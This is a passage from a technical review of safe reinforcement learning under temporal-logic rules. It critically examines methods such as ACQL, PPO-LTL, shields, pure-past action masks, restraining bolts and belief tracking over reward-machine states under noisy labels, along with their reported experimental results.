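Suppose one path leads through lava for a single step and another for 50 steps. Their total costs are 1 and 50, so a network that predicts totals has to estimate how long the agent will stay in the lava. If $g$ is −1 in lava and 1 elsewhere, the minimum of $g$ is −1 along both paths. Manganaris and colleagues argue that this turns a difficult prediction into a simpler classification, since a strict rule only requires predicting whether a violation will happen. The minimum doesn't work for harms that accumulate, such as a motor wearing a little at every step, because no single moment is the worst. The designer still needs a total and a budget for those.

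The safety network learns from one step at a time, with the target

$$y = \gamma_c \min\big(g,\ Q^c(s',a')\big) + (1-\gamma_c)\, g,$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to an optimal solution in finite environments if $\gamma_c$ approaches 1 slowly enough and every state has an acceptable action. In their experiments $\gamma_c$ rose from 0.80 to at most 0.98, because the network didn't learn accurately without a cap.

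The cap limits how far ahead the agent can detect danger. Let $g$ be 1 on safe steps and −1 in lava, and let the agent be $k$ steps from lava it can no longer avoid. The target safety value is then $1 - 2\gamma_c^k$. This is negative, meaning unsafe, only when the lava is at most 3 steps away for $\gamma_c = 0.80$, or at most 34 steps away for $\gamma_c = 0.98$. Even at 0.98, the network therefore rates a state 40 steps from an unavoidable fall as safe. A range of 34 steps should be enough for a robot that can stop quickly, but it may be too short for the delivery robot with a duty to rescue people, whose decisive mistake could come long before the deadline.

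A more serious weakness is that $Q^c$ is an average. Manganaris and colleagues set $\ell = 0$ and recommend this for any task. With the same values of $g$, a policy that breaks the rule with probability $p$ has an expected minimum of $1 - 2p$, so it passes whenever $p$ is below 50%. In the grid with random moves, an agent that walks beside lava for ten steps has a 12% chance of falling in and an expected minimum of 0.76, so it passes easily. To keep the probability below 1%, the designer would have to set $\ell = 0.98$. Using the minimum makes the limit easier to choose, but in a random environment the designer still has to decide how much risk to accept.

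### Learning from the wrong destination

The reward in ACQL is 1 for each step the agent spends near the final goal after completing the earlier stages. An agent that starts by acting randomly may never get that far, in which case it gets no reward to learn from.

ACQL addresses this problem using the automaton's progress events. In $q_0$ the agent receives the location of the wood as input, and in $q_1$ the location of the workbench. Since the policy takes a location as its goal, the learner can apply hindsight experience replay, an existing technique for learning from failures. The learner takes an episode in which the agent looked for wood and ended up by the river, replaces the goal with the river, and gives a reward of 1 for the steps close to the river. The episode is now an example of how to reach the river. After many such episodes, the network can estimate how to reach locations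 in general, including the wood.

This requires someone to know where the wood is, because each goal has to be a point in the agent's state space. In an open world, the agent would often have to search for the wood first. The network also estimates value only for the current goal, which Manganaris and colleagues list as a limitation. The agent can therefore be as short-sighted as the hierarchical reward-machine learner.

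### Five tasks and three robots

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five tasks each. The forbidden regions had no physical walls, so the agent could learn about them only from the rule. Each method trained for 5 million steps with five random seeds, then ran 16 test episodes of 1,000 steps for each seed.

The first comparison method was Toro Icarte and colleagues' counterfactual reward-machine learner with reward shaping, in which a violation ends the episode. The second, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every step that breaks a rule. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for the point mass, the quadcopter and the four-legged robot, in that order.

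| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two goals in order | 83.8, 100, 98.8 | 98.8, 98.8, 91.2 | 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8, 92.5, 98.8 | 100, 92.5, 76.2 | 61.3, 0, 2.5 |
| One goal, never enter a region | 100, 95.0, 85.0 | 0, 15.0, 8.8 | 3.8, 2.5, 3.8 |
| Stay out of a region until the first goal, then reach the second | 60.0, 97.5, 87.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
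| Alternate between two goals, never enter a region | 62.5, 82.5, 77.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

For the last task, success meant at least one full loop without a violation.

The fourth task has the same form as the lava rule. On this task, ACQL's success rate with the point mass averaged 60% across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. Those figures are possible only if three runs succeeded in every test episode and the other two failed in every one.

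Putting a rule into the reward probably isn't the main cause of the reward machine's near-zero results, since this learner also failed on tasks without any forbidden region, apart from one task with the point mass. Over the first four tasks it averaged about 6%, compared with 91.5% for ACQL. When Manganaris and colleagues removed hindsight relabelling from ACQL, its average on those tasks fell to 12.9%, so the missing relabelling alone could account for roughly nine-tenths of the gap. Because the reward machine learner rarely reached its goal, its results can't show whether ending the episode is a good way to enforce a rule.

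The Logical Options Framework is the more useful comparison because it reached its goals reliably when nothing was forbidden. Its success rate fell sharply once a forbidden region appeared, despite the penalty of 1,000. This fits the earlier finding that a large penalty doesn't reliably produce a safe and useful policy. But the success rate doesn't show whether the agent entered the region or learned from the penalty to avoid the goal as well.

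Manganaris and colleagues also replaced the minimum in ACQL with a discounted sum of costs. On the tasks with a forbidden region, success fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four limits they tried. (Their main results average 87.5% on the same tasks if we leave out the loop, and they don't explain why this differs from 75.4%, but the drop is large either way.) The summed version had no multiplier. It ruled out actions whose predicted total cost was above the limit, so a small prediction error could block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. The result is good evidence for using the minimum in a learner that filters actions, but it doesn't show that multiplier methods would do as badly with summed costs.

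Manganaris and colleagues did not compare against any multiplier method. They left out standard constrained learners because these need significant changes to handle LTL tasks.

For a hardware test, they trained a policy to move a robot arm's gripper to three points in a storage cabinet, in order, without hitting the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm in a real cabinet. The simulation matched the cabinet's geometry perfectly, and they give no success rate for the real arm, so this demonstrates that the policy can transfer under favourable conditions. They leave partial observability and differences between simulation and reality to future work.

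ACQL also accepts only rules that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent. Such an automaton handles runs that never end and accepts those that visit an accepting state infinitely often. It can express "visit the charging pad again and again" but not "eventually settle on the charging pad and stay there forever".

### One multiplier per rule

PPO-LTL, the method of Zhang and colleagues from the earlier comparison of constrained learners, keeps the summed cost and the multiplier. Each rule has its own automaton, which monitors the agent and emits a cost when the rule is broken. The designer chooses a weight for each rule, so a collision can cost more than drifting out of lane. The policy update then uses

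$$\hat A_{\text{mix}} = \hat A_r - \sum_k \lambda_k \hat A_c^{(k)},$$

where $\hat A_r$ is the estimated advantage for reward and $\hat A_c^{(k)}$ the one for the cost of rule $k$. Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises or falls with its own rule's cost, as in the ordinary CMDP training loop.

Separate multipliers matter because, under a shared budget, an agent can exceed the limit on one rule by staying below the limit on another. Suppose collisions have a weight of 5 and a budget of 0.01, and speeding has a weight of 1 and a budget of 0.05. The combined budget is $5 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.10$. An agent that never speeds could then have a collision cost of 0.02, twice what the designer intended. Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem covers only this combined version, with one multiplier. Its guarantee on the budget is also nearly empty, because the quantity it bounds can't exceed the largest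 possible gap between cost and budget, and the bound is of that same order however long training lasts.

PPO-LTL also imposes a cost for liveness, which stays high while a goal remains unmet. In ACQL, by contrast, goals affect only the reward. If a crash ends the episode, the liveness cost stops accumulating, so a badly chosen weight could make crashing better for the agent than continuing.

The designer must still write the rule correctly. One of Zhang and colleagues' driving examples is $\mathsf{G}(\text{intersection} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{green})$, which means that whenever the car is in an intersection, the light is eventually green. A car that runs a red light satisfies this formula as soon as the light turns green. A rule against entering on red would be $\mathsf{G}(\text{enters intersection} \rightarrow \text{green})$.

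### Does PPO-LTL reduce violations?

In ZonesEnv, the environment with coloured zones, Zhang and colleagues tried four cost limits, including those of the two versions compared earlier. None brought the wall-hit rate below plain PPO's 3.7%, and the strictest limit had the highest rate, 6.7%. These results don't support their claim that the method consistently reduces safety violations.

Wall hits are a poor test in any case, because in ZonesEnv they reduce the reward, while the cost comes from breaking rules such as "avoid blue until green". The relevant measure is how often each agent broke those rules, but Zhang and colleagues report a violation cost only for PPO-Lagrangian, not for PPO or PPO-LTL. So we can't tell from the ZonesEnv results whether the automaton reduced the violations it was meant to detect.

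In CARLA, the driving simulator, both versions had fewer collisions per step than PPO on average, but the difference could have been luck. The further tests make the improvement look even less certain:

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.229 ± 0.153 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 (strict version) | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.273 ± 0.199 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 (relaxed version) | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.08 |
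| 0.5 | 0.395 ± 0.130 | 0.01 |

If the limit controlled collisions, the collision rate should rise as the limit loosens, but here it goes up and down. The strict version had the fewest collisions but also the highest average cost, 0.25 against a limit of 0.02. If both figures use the same scale, that cost is more than ten times the limit.

Removing the collision rule gave a collision rate of 0.159, lower than that of the relaxed version with all its rules. Of the 20 variations that Zhang and colleagues report besides the two main versions, 6 had a higher average collision rate than PPO. One variation, which penalized only collisions and used no temporal logic, completed 27% of the route on average, slightly more than the best PPO-LTL version, with a collision rate of 0.193. Most of the driving rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road, can be checked without memory of earlier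 events, so CARLA is a weak test of rules about event order.

There may be a real benefit that three short training runs are too few to detect, but these results don't support the word "consistently". The monitors added little training time in the experiments, about 4% in ZonesEnv and less than 1% in CARLA.

### Switching after a rule is satisfied

A planner with a complete model of a small environment can calculate exactly the best trade-off between a task and a rule. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, maximise the probability of satisfying one formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another at or above a threshold $\tau$. Both formulas must be co-safe, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to prove that the agent has satisfied them. "Visit the workbench" is co-safe, but "never touch lava" is not, because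 the agent could always touch it later.

The smallest example shows why the agent needs both memory and randomness. A robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Its goal is to reach an exit, and it must pass an inspection with a probability of at least 0.9. In room 1, each attempt at the inspection succeeds 10% of the time, and the robot can try again. In room 2, it can choose the exit or the inspection, but not both.

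In room 1 the robot should keep trying until it passes the inspection and then leave, which achieves both aims. A policy based only on the robot's position can't do this, because that position is the same before and after the inspection. In room 2 the robot should take the exit with probability 0.2. Overall it passes the inspection with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ and reaches the exit with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

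Xuan and Wang build one automaton for the task formula and one for the rule formula, and plan over triples of an environment state and two automaton states. They prove that three policies are always enough. The agent follows a mixed policy, which may randomise, until it satisfies one of the formulas. It then switches to one of the other two policies, each of which maximises the probability of satisfying one remaining formula. The proof relies on the fact that a satisfied co-safe formula stays satisfied, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. A linear program finds the mixed policy.

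They tested this on a grid of 20 cells. The task was to visit A and then B, and the rule was to visit C. The corridor to C has two cells where each move has a 20% chance of slipping into a barrier, which makes success impossible, so no policy reaches C more than 64% of the time. For thresholds up to about 0.21, the rule does not reduce task performance, because a robot that does its task first and then heads for C already gets there that often. Above that, the mixed policy randomises in a single cell and shifts more probability towards C as the threshold rises. Each solution took about 0.002 seconds.

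This method is planning rather than learning, and it needs every transition probability. The restriction to co-safe formulas also excludes most prohibitions. Xuan and Wang note that the method can be extended to all of LTL, but that the simple switch doesn't carry over directly because satisfaction can then depend on the agent's behavior over an infinite run.

### What a separate cost gains

A single reward machine can express safety constraints too, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, but the penalty must grow with the reward. In the earlier example, a penalty of 100 for crossing the lava left the agent indifferent between the safe tunnel and a treasure worth 100. If the treasure were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 1,100 for the agent to prefer the tunnel. The penalty comes one step after the treasure, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty of 1,100 reduces the return by 990, to 10,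 the same as the tunnel's. With a separate cost and a 1% limit on the probability of a violation, the agent may take the treasure route in at most 1% of episodes, whatever the treasure is worth. The designer can also change the task without recalculating anything in the rule.

Separate numbers for reward and cost also make the results easier to check. A separate cost would show whether the coffee robot got a reward of 0 because it broke a decoration or just because it didn't finish the delivery.

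A rule expressed as a constraint keeps the advantages of the reward machine. For each real step, a learner can calculate the cost that step would have had from every automaton state, just as it calculates rewards with counterfactual experience. This would suit ACQL, which is off-policy, but not PPO-LTL.

However, none of these experiments measured the gain from the separation alone. That would require training the same algorithm twice with the same automaton and goals, once with the rule as a penalty and once as a cost. ACQL differed from the reward-machine learner in too many other ways to isolate this effect, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a reward machine. For now, the case for a separate cost rests mainly on the argument about penalties.

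A separate cost also doesn't keep the agent safe while the multiplier is still adapting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that physical systems often need further safeguards. ACQL has no multiplier, but during training it chose a random action 10% of the time without using either network, so it could step into a forbidden region it had already learned to avoid.

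## Blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

A shield checks every action before the agent takes it, including the random exploratory moves that ACQL left unchecked. It can use the same kind of automaton as a reward machine or a constraint, but it must also predict which actions could lead the agent into the lava, whereas a cost is assigned only after the agent has touched it.

### Building a shield

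Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out. The agent controls a valve that lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when it is open, and it earns reward for saving energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve also has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. They build the shield in four steps:

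1. The designer writes an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that covers only what matters for the rule. For the tank, it tracks how fast the water level can change but ignores energy use. It lists what *could* happen after each action, without probabilities.
2. A program translates the rule into a safety automaton. Here the automaton remembers how recently the valve switched.
3. The program pairs the states of the abstraction with those of the automaton and treats the result as a game. In each round the environment makes any move the abstraction allows, and then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches its rejecting state. The program deletes the losing states, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region $W$, from which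 the agent can stay safe forever.
4. While the agent acts, the shield permits only actions that keep the game inside $W$:

$$\text{permitted}(g, l) = \{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ is the latest observation and $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

The tank's game has 602 states. Solving it produces a shield that stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The 93-litre limit comes from solving the game and isn't written into the rule. This ability to plan ahead is the main advantage of a shield over a monitor that only detects violations.

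A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. In the second case, the agent can also rank, say, three actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The agent never breaks the rule, during or after training, whatever the learning algorithm does, provided that the agent starts in the winning region, the shield receives correct observations, and the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The shield blocks an action only if it would risk a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

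The condition on the abstraction is the difficult one to meet in an open world. If the abstraction treats lava as fixed and the agent digs out a block that was holding some back, the lava flows somewhere the abstraction ruled out. In the game, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. In the tank example, such an observation leads to a "paradise state" from which the agent always wins, so the shield permits every action from then on, whereas a designer who expects surprises would probably prefer the agent to stop.

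The method works well in smaller environments. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in two seconds for a simulated car that had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield forced the agent to surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored as well as it did without a shield. However, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

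### How much risk to allow

The game ignores how likely each event is, which makes the shield very cautious when moves are random. Consider the grid with lava before the agent has finished its errand with the wood. Any move from a cell beside the lava has at least a 1.25% chance of ending in the lava. If the agent never slips when it stands still, the shield will let it step onto such a cell, since it could stand there safely forever. The shield will then forbid every move, even the one directly away from the lava. This isn't strictly a deadlock, because the agent can always stand still, but it will never fetch the wood.

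Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. For a step along the shore, the safest continuation is to stand still forever, so the risk is 0.0125. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 forbids the step, and one with a threshold of 0.02 allows it.

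The stricter shield leaves the agent stuck on the shore again. If the agent can also slip while standing still, no action passes, and Pranger and Könighofer's shield then falls back on the least risky one. For a shield that looks 15 steps ahead, that is the step inland, which has a risk of about 1.3%, compared with about 2.5% for another step along the shore.

The looser shield has the opposite problem. It allows the step along the shore every time, and after 100 such steps the chance of having touched lava is

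$$1 - 0.9875^{100} \approx 72\%.$$

Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the agent then takes another risk. A threshold on each step therefore doesn't limit the total risk over an episode.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, deal with this by requiring the thresholds for all the steps to add up to no more than the limit for the episode. Their shield hands control to a backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, whenever the agent's chosen action is too risky. Any later violation must then follow some last action that the shield let through, and the risk from that point on was below that step's threshold. Adding up the thresholds therefore bounds the risk from the actions it lets through. (The backup policy must also be safe enough from the starting state, and the shield must estimate the risks correctly.)

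The simplest way to set the threshold is to divide the limit equally among the steps. A 1% limit over 100 steps gives a threshold of 0.0001, and a step beside the lava has a risk of 0.0125, which is 125 times too high. A 20% limit raises the threshold to 0.002, which still blocks the first step along the shore, although 17 such steps would have a combined risk of only 19%. The designer could instead set a threshold of 0.013 for 15 of the steps and near zero for the rest, but would then have to know in advance when the agent will reach the lava.

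Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, and averaged the results over five runs. With either threshold, the shielded agent earned a high reward early in training and had few violations, but not zero. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route. The shield had a threshold of zero and treated the opponent as if it could make the worst possible move at any time. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. The software lists every state of its model individually, so for now it works only in small environments.

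### Rules that look only at the past

Pure-past action masking does without a model of how the environment behaves. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, give each action its own formula about the history so far, and the agent can choose the action only when the formula is true. The formulas use temporal logic with operators that look backwards, such as "once", $\mathsf{O}\,\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ is true now or was true at some earlier step. For the lava rule, the formula for moving north could be

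$$\neg\,\text{lava to the north}\ \vee\ \mathsf{O}\,(\text{workbench} \wedge \mathsf{O}\,\text{wood}).$$

The agent may step north if there is no lava there, or if it has already taken wood to the workbench. Checking this takes little computation, since the mask only has to store whether each part of the formula was true at the previous step. The automaton for a shield, by contrast, can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule.

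The mask doesn't predict what an action will lead to. The formula above lets the agent walk east along the shore and slip into lava on its north side. To prevent this, the designer has to know that the agent slips and write another rule. For the water tank, the mask forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, just as the shield does, but the designer had to supply that number. If a new pipe lets in 3 litres per second, three seconds can add 9 litres and the limit should be 90. The shield's limit would change to 90 once someone corrected the abstraction, but with a mask, someone has to notice that 93 is no longer right. Varricchione and colleagues also assume that the formulas never forbid every action at once, and the designer has to make sure of this.

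They prove that masks are as expressive as shields, meaning that every shield has a mask that permits exactly the same actions. But the mask in the proof has access to the state of the shield's abstraction and copies its permitted actions from the finished shield, so someone still has to solve the game first.

A mask works best when the designer already knows which action to forbid and when. In one test, a boat had to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It lost 1 point per step and gained 3 for reaching a checkpoint from the correct side, so it could gain points overall by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. An ordinary learner did this and scored 0 for progress around the track. The agent learned to sail proper laps with a mask that allowed moving west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, and that set similar rules for the other directions.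 As with the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug, the designer knew about the exploit before writing the rule.

### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a bolt named after the device that limits what droids can do in *Star Wars*. The bolt monitors the environment with its own sensors and gives the agent extra reward when the trace satisfies a temporal formula, but it does not block any actions. It also gives the agent the current automaton state.

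This is similar to a reward machine, except that one party can design the agent and another the bolt. In one example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party must give each guest exactly one of each and no alcohol to children. The robot can't recognise individual guests or remember whom it has served, but the bolt can. To learn the rule, the robot needs only the extra reward and the automaton state. De Giacomo and colleagues also attached the same bolt to two players of the video game Breakout, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot. Both learned to clear the bricks from left to right, using different policies.

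De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee compliance during or after training. A bolt may require something the agent can't do, and, like any rule built into the reward, it needs rewards that are large enough compared with the agent's own. Varricchione and colleagues compared a bolt with a mask in a version of the party with four guests, over 10 runs of 4,000 episodes each. The agent with the bolt broke the rule a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent couldn't break it and also learned to complete all four deliveries sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to choose from.

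### Shields from learned models

According to Manganaris and colleagues, shields can enforce safety more robustly than penalties, but they typically need known dynamics or a discrete abstraction of the environment. Some recent methods learn part of this knowledge while the agent trains.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are. The learner counts what happens after each action, calculates a range for each probability, and updates the shield as the ranges narrow. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

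The robust version seems the obvious choice for safety, but it can prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show an action to be acceptable. The step along the shore shows how much data this can take. Its true risk is 0.0125 and the limit is 0.02. One of the methods that Brorholt and colleagues use is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which in its basic form gives a range that extends

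$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed frequency after $n$ attempts, where $\delta$ is the chance that the range is wrong. With $\delta = 0.05$, the top of the range falls below 0.02 only after about 33,000 attempts at this one step, during which the agent would touch lava about 410 times. A robust shield would block the step long before then. An optimistic shield would allow it from the start, and would also allow steps that turn out to be far more dangerous until enough accidents had happened. Brorholt and colleagues also use a simple point estimate of each probability, which needs much less data but takes no account of how uncertain it is.

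Goodall and Belardinelli go further and offer versions of their shield for a known model, a learned model and no model. Without a model, a "safety critic" learns to predict how likely each action is to lead to a violation. For larger environments they use DreamerV3, which learns a compressed simulation of its environment (a world model), and the shield uses this to simulate what might follow each action. They report that, compared with similar methods built on DreamerV3, this version reliably reduced violations while still achieving good returns. That is a weaker result than preventing violations, and the guarantee for this version holds only if the model's predicted probabilities match real frequencies.

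Limiting the risk of a whole episode requires a low risk threshold for each action, and risks that low are hard to verify. To confirm by simulation alone, with 95% confidence, that an action's risk is below 0.0001, the shield would need about 30,000 simulated runs without a violation for every action it checks. The safety critic doesn't need these runs, but it has to be accurate about events that almost never occurred in its training data. Simulation also can't reveal a hazard that the world model hasn't learned. If lava never flowed into a tunnel during training, the model probably won't simulate it.

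### Removing the shield after training

Alshiekh and colleagues explain that an agent trained with a shield that replaces its unsafe actions cannot safely do without the shield later. When the agent chooses to drive into a wall and the shield makes it turn instead, the learning algorithm must assign a reward to the original choice. A penalty teaches the agent, without a crash, to avoid that choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. If the algorithm instead assigns the reward for turning, driving at the wall appears as good as turning away, and the agent has no incentive to avoid it.

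In one grid where the robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only one shielded agent found the best route. It submitted three ranked actions at each step and received no penalty for unsafe ones, so it also learned the least about the hazard. The agents that were penalized took longer routes.

If a shield offers only safe actions, the agent never tries the forbidden ones, so a learner that keeps a table of values never updates its estimates for them. If every step has a reward of −1 and all estimates start at 0, the forbidden actions keep higher estimates than any action the agent has taken, and the agent would try them first if the shield were removed.

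Neither Alshiekh and colleagues nor Pranger and Könighofer report how their trained agents behaved with the shield switched off. If a shield works by replacing unsafe actions, a designer can get some idea of this without the risk of switching it off, by counting how often it still replaces the agent's actions late in training.

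## When the agent cannot see hazards reliably

A shield's guarantee holds only if the shield receives correct observations, and an automaton tracks a rule correctly only if its labels are true. These conditions can fail when a hazard is hidden, like lava behind a wall, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which cell is dangerous. They can also fail when the labelling function misclassifies a visible hazard, for example by labelling lava as orange wool.

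Better training can correct the agent's wrong label, but it can't show the agent lava that is hidden from its observations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. If the agent observes the full state, giving it the true labels doesn't change the best possible behaviour, because the state already determines them. If part of the state is hidden, the true labels can greatly increase the reward the agent can earn. In their example, the environment stays in one of two equally likely states, which look identical to the agent, and the agent earns 1 per step for the action that matches the state. Without labels it can only guess, so it earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a label that reveals the state, it can earn 1 per step.

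### A detector that is right 95% of the time

Suppose 2% of the cells the agent is about to enter contain lava. A detector catches 95% of the lava and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe cells. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{lava} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28,$$

$$P(\text{lava} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.98} \approx 0.0011.$$

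Nearly three quarters of the alarms are false because safe cells are much more common than lava. The risk of entering a single cell without an alarm is small, but it accumulates over many cells. If the steps are independent, an agent that enters 1,000 cells where the detector raised no alarm has about a 66% chance of touching lava at least once. To bring that chance below 1% with the same false alarm rate, the detector would have to detect about 99.95% of the lava.

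A cost budget doesn't help if the costs come from the same detector. If an agent enters only cells that the detector doesn't flag, its recorded cost is zero, so the Lagrange multiplier never rises, however much lava the agent touches.

Looking at the same cell twice might help, but a detector that missed the lava because the tunnel is dark will probably miss it again. Two reports of no lava would reduce the risk from 0.0011 to about 0.00006 only if the errors on the two looks were independent.

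### One wrong label

These errors persist in an automaton because it computes each state from the previous one. The table shows the effect of a single wrong label under the lava rule.

| Wrong label | Recorded state | True state | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports wood that isn't there | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | After a visit to the workbench, the automaton permits lava for the rest of the episode |
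| Misses wood | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | The agent finishes the errand, but a legal crossing counts as a violation |
| Reports lava that isn't there | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | $q_0$ | The agent pays for a violation that never happened |
| Misses lava the agent touched | $q_0$ | $q_{\text{rej}}$ | The violation goes unrecorded |

The automaton can recover from a missed detection of wood if the agent passes another tree and goes back to the workbench, but once it enters $q_2$ or $q_{\text{rej}}$, it stays there whatever the later labels are. With a false alarm rate of 5% per step, the chance of at least one false report of wood within 20 steps is 64%.

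### A belief over automaton states

Instead of committing to one automaton state, the learner can keep a probability for each. If the detector assigns probability $P_t(\sigma)$ to each set $\sigma$ of propositions at step $t$, the update is

$$b_{t+1}(q') = \sum_{q,\,\sigma} \mathbb{1}\big[\delta(q,\sigma) = q'\big]\; b_t(q)\, P_t(\sigma).$$

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example in which the coffee robot's office has 108 cells and two coffee machines, so the prior probability of coffee is 2/108. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it signals coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 0.65. After that signal, a robot that was almost certain it had no coffee should assign 0.35 to having none, 0.65 to having some, and 0.0001 to having already delivered it.

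Tracking a belief over states also changes the cost the agent assigns under the lava rule. Suppose, as before, that a wood detector fires with a posterior of 0.65, and the agent then definitely visits the workbench. The belief is 0.65 on $q_2$ and 0.35 on $q_0$, so stepping onto lava has an expected cost of 0.35, whereas a learner that picks the likelier state, $q_2$, would record a cost of zero.

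Li and colleagues find two faults in this update. First, it treats every label as independent evidence, even when the labels share a cause. In their example, a mining robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite and assigns a probability of 0.3 to a cell containing gold. The formula raises the probability that the robot has gold to 0.51 after it digs there twice, and to $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$ digs. The correct value stays at 0.3, since the cell either contains gold or doesn't.

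The update also can't revise an earlier belief when later observations contradict it. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.28 to having just stepped in lava, then sees clearly that it is standing on an orange carpet. Its belief in $q_{\text{rej}}$ should fall to zero, but the formula leaves it at 0.28 because no transition leads out of that state.

### Reversing through a red light

Li and colleagues compare three ways to track the automaton state. The "naive" method turns each label into a yes or no and runs the automaton as usual. Independent belief updating uses the formula above. Temporal dependency modelling predicts the probability of each automaton state from the whole history, using a trained recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Li and colleagues prove that when part of the environment is hidden, only temporal dependency modelling can always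 produce the correct belief, and that it needs an ideal network to do so.

They describe how the trained agents behaved in three environments:

| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold mining | Digs at one likely cell, which holds pyrite, and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
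| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

The agent can't see the traffic light's colour when it reverses into the junction, because its only camera faces forward. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method records "no violation" whenever the agent does this. The agent receives the penalty for running a red light only when it gets home, so it probably has difficulty connecting the penalty with a crossing that the automaton recorded as legal.

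Each of three chores in the kitchen has a 1/3 chance of being done already, and the agent must enter the kitchen to find out. Independent updating counts every step outside as another chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, it gives a probability of about 95% that all three are done, but the true probability is 1/27, or about 4%.

All three methods learned effective policies in a fourth environment, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The labels were uncertain mainly when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agent could resolve the uncertainty by driving closer.

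In all four environments, an agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as one with the true labels and performed about as well in the end. Recurrent PPO without a reward machine made little progress in any of them.

However, the best method needs the most information. In every environment except the gold mine, Li and colleagues trained each network on 2,000 episodes with the correct labels and automaton states. For the traffic light and the kitchen, they kept training it on correctly labelled data while the policy learned. The agent also received the true rewards throughout training. A simulator can supply these labels, states and rewards, but a physical robot that can't tell when it has run a red light has no way to obtain them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be inaccurate for transitions that are rare in its data; for a safety rule, those are likely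 to be the violations.

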